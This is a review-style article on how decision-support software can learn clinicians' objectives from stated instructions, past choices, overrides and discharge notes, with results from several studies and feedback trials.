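### An experiment with instructions and past choices

A developer can give a language model someone's instructions or past choices without writing a reward function. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two inputs in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI system that would make similar choices on their behalf. They could look at their earlier choices while writing, and afterward they made 13 new choices themselves.

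The researchers used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the new choices. It was right 74% of the time when given a person's first 13 choices, 71% when given only the instructions, and 65% when given neither. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did with the instructions, as long as those choices weren't from the easiest pairs.

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people struggling to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote a description of each person from their first 13 choices, predictions based on that description were right 73% of the time. The descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the instructions people wrote. This shows that the information can be put into words. But Claude based its descriptions on people's choices, so they don't show how well people could explain their own preferences with more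 help.

The difference also varied a lot from person to person. Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% of people correctly judged which source would work better for them, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

When a doctor's instructions and records led to different predictions, Claude, given both, followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A hospital that gives a language model both sources may therefore be settling these conflicts in a way that nobody there chose, and switching models could change how they are settled. The wording of the request may matter too, since *Alignment Revisited* found that small changes to a prompt could reverse a model's choice.

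The advantage of past choices may not carry over to clinicians, partly because of how Ellis and Huang measured it. They counted a prediction as right if it matched what the person chose next. This test is sensible for lotteries, but it rewards a system for repeating a person's mistakes.

The lottery choices were also easier to interpret than medical records, because everyone could see the odds, both options were always available, and the money was for the person choosing. Clinicians may also be better than the public at explaining their decisions, because they do it for colleagues and students, or they may recite a guideline they don't follow. Ellis and Huang note that their kind of test becomes harder to interpret when people say what is socially desirable, because it is then unclear which preferences are true.

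### Getting information from biased statements

Statements can be useful even when they are poor predictions. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses them to account for hidden differences between people. Suppose one job-seeker reports a 90% chance of accepting a job whatever it pays, and another reports 90% if the wage is high and 10% if it is low. Both may exaggerate how willing they are to work, but their answers still show that the second cares more about pay.

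In an invented example, a hospital wants to know whether a new blood-testing clinic would lead doctors to prescribe more blood thinners. Some doctors already have a clinic nearby, but they may be more or less cautious than the others. In a survey, all the doctors say how often they would prescribe blood thinners for patients like A.

| | Cautious doctors | Willing doctors |
|---|---|---|
| How often they say they would prescribe | 50% | 90% |
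| How often they prescribe without a clinic | 20% | 60% |
| How often they prescribe with a clinic | 30% | 70% |
| Their share of doctors without a clinic | 80% | 20% |
| Their share of doctors with a clinic | 20% | 80% |

The average prescribing rate is 62% among doctors with a clinic nearby and 28% among those without one, a difference of 34 percentage points. Among doctors who gave the same survey answer, the difference is only 10 points. The other 24 points arise because willing doctors are more likely to have a clinic nearby. The survey answers separated willing doctors from the rest, even though every doctor overstated their prescribing by at least 20 points.

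In symbols, the prescribing rate if all doctors were in situation *x* is

μ(*x*) = Σ P(prescribe | *x*, answer *p*) × P(answer *p*)

where the sum covers all the survey answers. If the two groups are the same size, this gives 40% without a clinic and 50% with one.

The method assumes that the hidden traits affecting both a doctor's situation and their prescribing also affect their survey answers. It also requires that doctors with different traits answer differently, and that each kind of doctor be found both with and without a clinic. If researchers can't match each doctor's answers to that doctor's prescriptions, the method usually gives a range instead of a single figure.

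Unrecorded frailty could still mislead the analyst, because a doctor's answer about a described patient gives information about the doctor but not about how frail that doctor's real patients are.

Méango and colleagues applied the method to retirement in the United States. In 2016, a survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. In 2018, it recorded their actual health and employment. The predictions implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on actual employment were smaller, and using the predictions to adjust for hidden differences between people changed them little. Bias in the predictions therefore seems to have mattered more here than hidden differences between people, though this conclusion depends on the survey answers having captured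 those differences.

The method can help software that advises doctors predict how prescribing would change under new conditions, but it doesn't show which weight the doctors are aiming to apply. It also gives a reason to keep doctors' statements even when they have proved inaccurate, because they may still distinguish one kind of doctor from another.

### Learning from rejected recommendations

Once the software is in use, it also receives *overrides*, which are clinicians' decisions to reject or change its recommendations. A review found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should learn from overrides instead of just trying to reduce them. It distinguishes five types of override, each calling for a different response.

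| Type of override | Why the clinician disagrees | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the software doesn't | The information the software has about patients |
| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and prefers another treatment | The reward function |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing, since the override shows no preference |
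| Protocol | A local rule requires something else | The software's record of local rules |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and the support on offer |

Only a judgement override should directly change the objective. If a doctor rejects a recommendation because a patient is frail, the hospital should start recording frailty.

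Singh and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignoring these differences with SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. Suppose the software recommends starting one, and 35 of 50 primary care clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they aren't confident they can prescribe it safely. Software that treated every override as a preference would rate the recommendation as poor and stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". A better response would be to keep the recommendation and add a checklist of the patient's relevant test results.

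They propose giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the area concerned. The weight is

β = β₀ + β₁κ

where κ is the clinician's estimated skill, from 0 to 1, and designers choose β₀ and β₁. This works only if they let skill count for enough. Treat the weights as votes, and suppose the 35 clinicians who reject the drug have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept it have a skill of 0.9. With β₀ and β₁ both equal to 1, the rejections still win by 42 votes to 28.5. With β₁ equal to 4, the acceptances win by 69 to 63.

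Another difficulty is that the skill estimates are circular. The software rates clinicians as skilled if its current reward function predicts their decisions well. If it starts out favouring referral to a cardiologist, the 35 who refer patients will seem skilled and the other 15 will not. Singh and colleagues recognise this and suggest starting with estimates based on training and experience, then checking whether the treatments the software favours lead to better outcomes. But that check has to separate the effect of a treatment from differences between the patients who received it, which is as difficult here as with any other medical records.

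They also warn that the software may be unable to correct itself. If it mistakenly stops recommending a drug, clinicians can no longer accept or reject that advice, so it gets no further evidence about the mistake. The override rate may even fall, which would look like an improvement. High acceptance isn't necessarily a good sign, since some clinicians accept nearly everything without much thought. They recommend occasionally testing recommendations the software has stopped making and comparing its advice with guidelines.

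Asking clinicians for a reason would help identify the type of override. Singh and colleagues suggest options that take one or two clicks, such as "patient preference" or "not comfortable initiating". But their design also includes a dashboard that shows supervisors where each clinician lacks skill. A nurse who expects a supervisor to see the answer may click "patient preference" instead of admitting to a lack of confidence, which would create a new mismatch between what clinicians say and why they act.

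Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, developed the framework while trying to improve clinicians' skills in a live service. The 35 clinicians serve only to illustrate the framework. The company is still testing the framework's predictions and plans to report the results separately. Until it does, the five types are most useful as a list of explanations to check before changing the objective.

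### Learning an objective from clinical notes

Notes are another source of evidence that doesn't require clinicians to answer extra questions. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward function from the summaries doctors write when patients leave hospital. It uses 25,370 intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose records were used in the earlier studies of inverse reinforcement learning.

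The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads each summary and scores the patient's course from 1, for a sudden death that treatment might have prevented, to 5, for survival with a good recovery. It also rates how much the summary reveals about the treatment of sepsis.
2. The researchers pair patients with different scores and fit a reward function that gives the better course a higher total. Pairs count for more if their scores are further apart and their summaries are more informative.
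3. They use the reward function to train software that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries themselves. The language model's scores matched theirs about as closely as their scores matched each other's (0.910 compared with 0.917, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The resulting reward also tracked recovery better than one based only on survival. Its correlation with the number of days patients spent alive without organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward.

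But a patient may recover despite poor treatment, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the decisions were good. The doctor also writes the summary after learning the outcome. The scores reflect the researchers' priorities too, because they instructed the language model how to rank outcomes. For example, a patient who newly needs dialysis at discharge should usually score 3. The reward function is therefore partly a stated objective, but much of that objective comes from the researchers.

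Tan and colleagues found that patients did better when their treatment was closer to the software's recommendations. The link with recovery was stronger than it was for software trained on survival alone, and the link with deaths was about as strong. The pattern also held, though more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

This doesn't show that following the software would help. It tends to recommend little treatment for less sick patients, as doctors do, and these patients usually recover. Sicker patients may receive higher doses than the software suggests and do worse because they are sicker. The researchers adjusted for several measures of illness at the start, but not for everything a doctor might see. They also compared the software with random recommendations, which had little relation to outcomes. A more demanding comparison would be a rule that always recommends a low dose,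 since it would also most closely match how the healthiest patients were treated.

The notes might be more useful for comparing stated and revealed objectives if researchers searched them for what the doctor was trying to do at the time. For example, a doctor who writes "avoid more fluid, lungs already wet" on the second day records an aim before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could then compare that aim with the fluids the patient received over the next few hours.

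### Showing clinicians their own decisions

A hospital can show clinicians the mismatch and let them respond, instead of deciding which source to follow. The closest well-tested method is audit and feedback, in which someone measures a clinician's practice, compares it with a standard and reports the result to the clinician. Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback*, updated in 2026, covers 292 randomised studies published up to June 2020.

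Across 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement in the desired practice was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and a quarter showed gains of more than 8.6 points. The pooled average, which gives larger studies more weight, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

Feedback tended to work better when it covered the individual clinician's practice, compared it with that of top performers, and came with a plan for improvement. It also had larger effects where practice was worse to begin with. Surprisingly, the effect was smaller in studies that gave feedback repeatedly. These patterns come mostly from comparing studies, so other differences between the studies could explain them.

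A trial at 47 American primary care practices tested feedback and two other ways of reducing antibiotic prescriptions for colds, flu and similar infections that antibiotics don't help. All 248 clinicians received education about the guidelines. Some then received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. Others had to type a justification into the patient's record whenever they prescribed an antibiotic, and others saw a list of alternative treatments. Some practices combined these methods. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports what happened in the year after the trial's interventions ended.

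| Method | Extra fall in prescribing over 18 months, compared with education alone | Prescribing rate when the method ended | Rate a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education alone | — | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 5.0 points (not significant) | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 7.0 points | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with top performers | 5.2 points | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Written justification had the largest effect while it lasted, but a year later only the clinicians who had received comparisons were still prescribing significantly less than those who had received education alone. The researchers suggest that careful prescribing may have become part of how these clinicians saw themselves. They also note that clinicians would quickly notice when an on-screen prompt disappeared, whereas the emailed comparisons had never been part of the prescribing process.

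The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, notes that education may have little effect on clinicians who already know the guideline. Yet prescribing also fell by 11 points in the practices that received only education. Some of that fall may have come from a wider trend or from clinicians knowing that researchers were watching. In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, but none of the three methods had a significant effect of its own. Without a comparison group, a hospital could easily credit its feedback for a change that would have happened anyway.

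For these infections, researchers knew which decision was right. With blood thinners, comparing doctors with their colleagues could spread a common mistake, such as an exaggerated fear of bleeding. The invented doctor might learn more from seeing the five refusals beside the stated weight of 1 and being asked how those patients differed. The doctor could then revise the weight, start prescribing for similar patients, or point out that the five were frail. Cochrane's results concern comparisons with professional standards and colleagues, so they don't show how well this kind of feedback would work.

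Feedback and requests for reasons also change the evidence the software learns from. The antibiotic trial suggests that having to justify a prescription makes clinicians less likely to write it. Suppose the software recommends a blood thinner and asks for a reason whenever a doctor declines. Some doctors may accept the advice just to avoid typing, and the software would count this as agreement. The hospital should therefore separately analyse decisions made before and after the questions began. It could also leave the questions out for randomly chosen patients, to see what doctors do when declining takes no extra effort.
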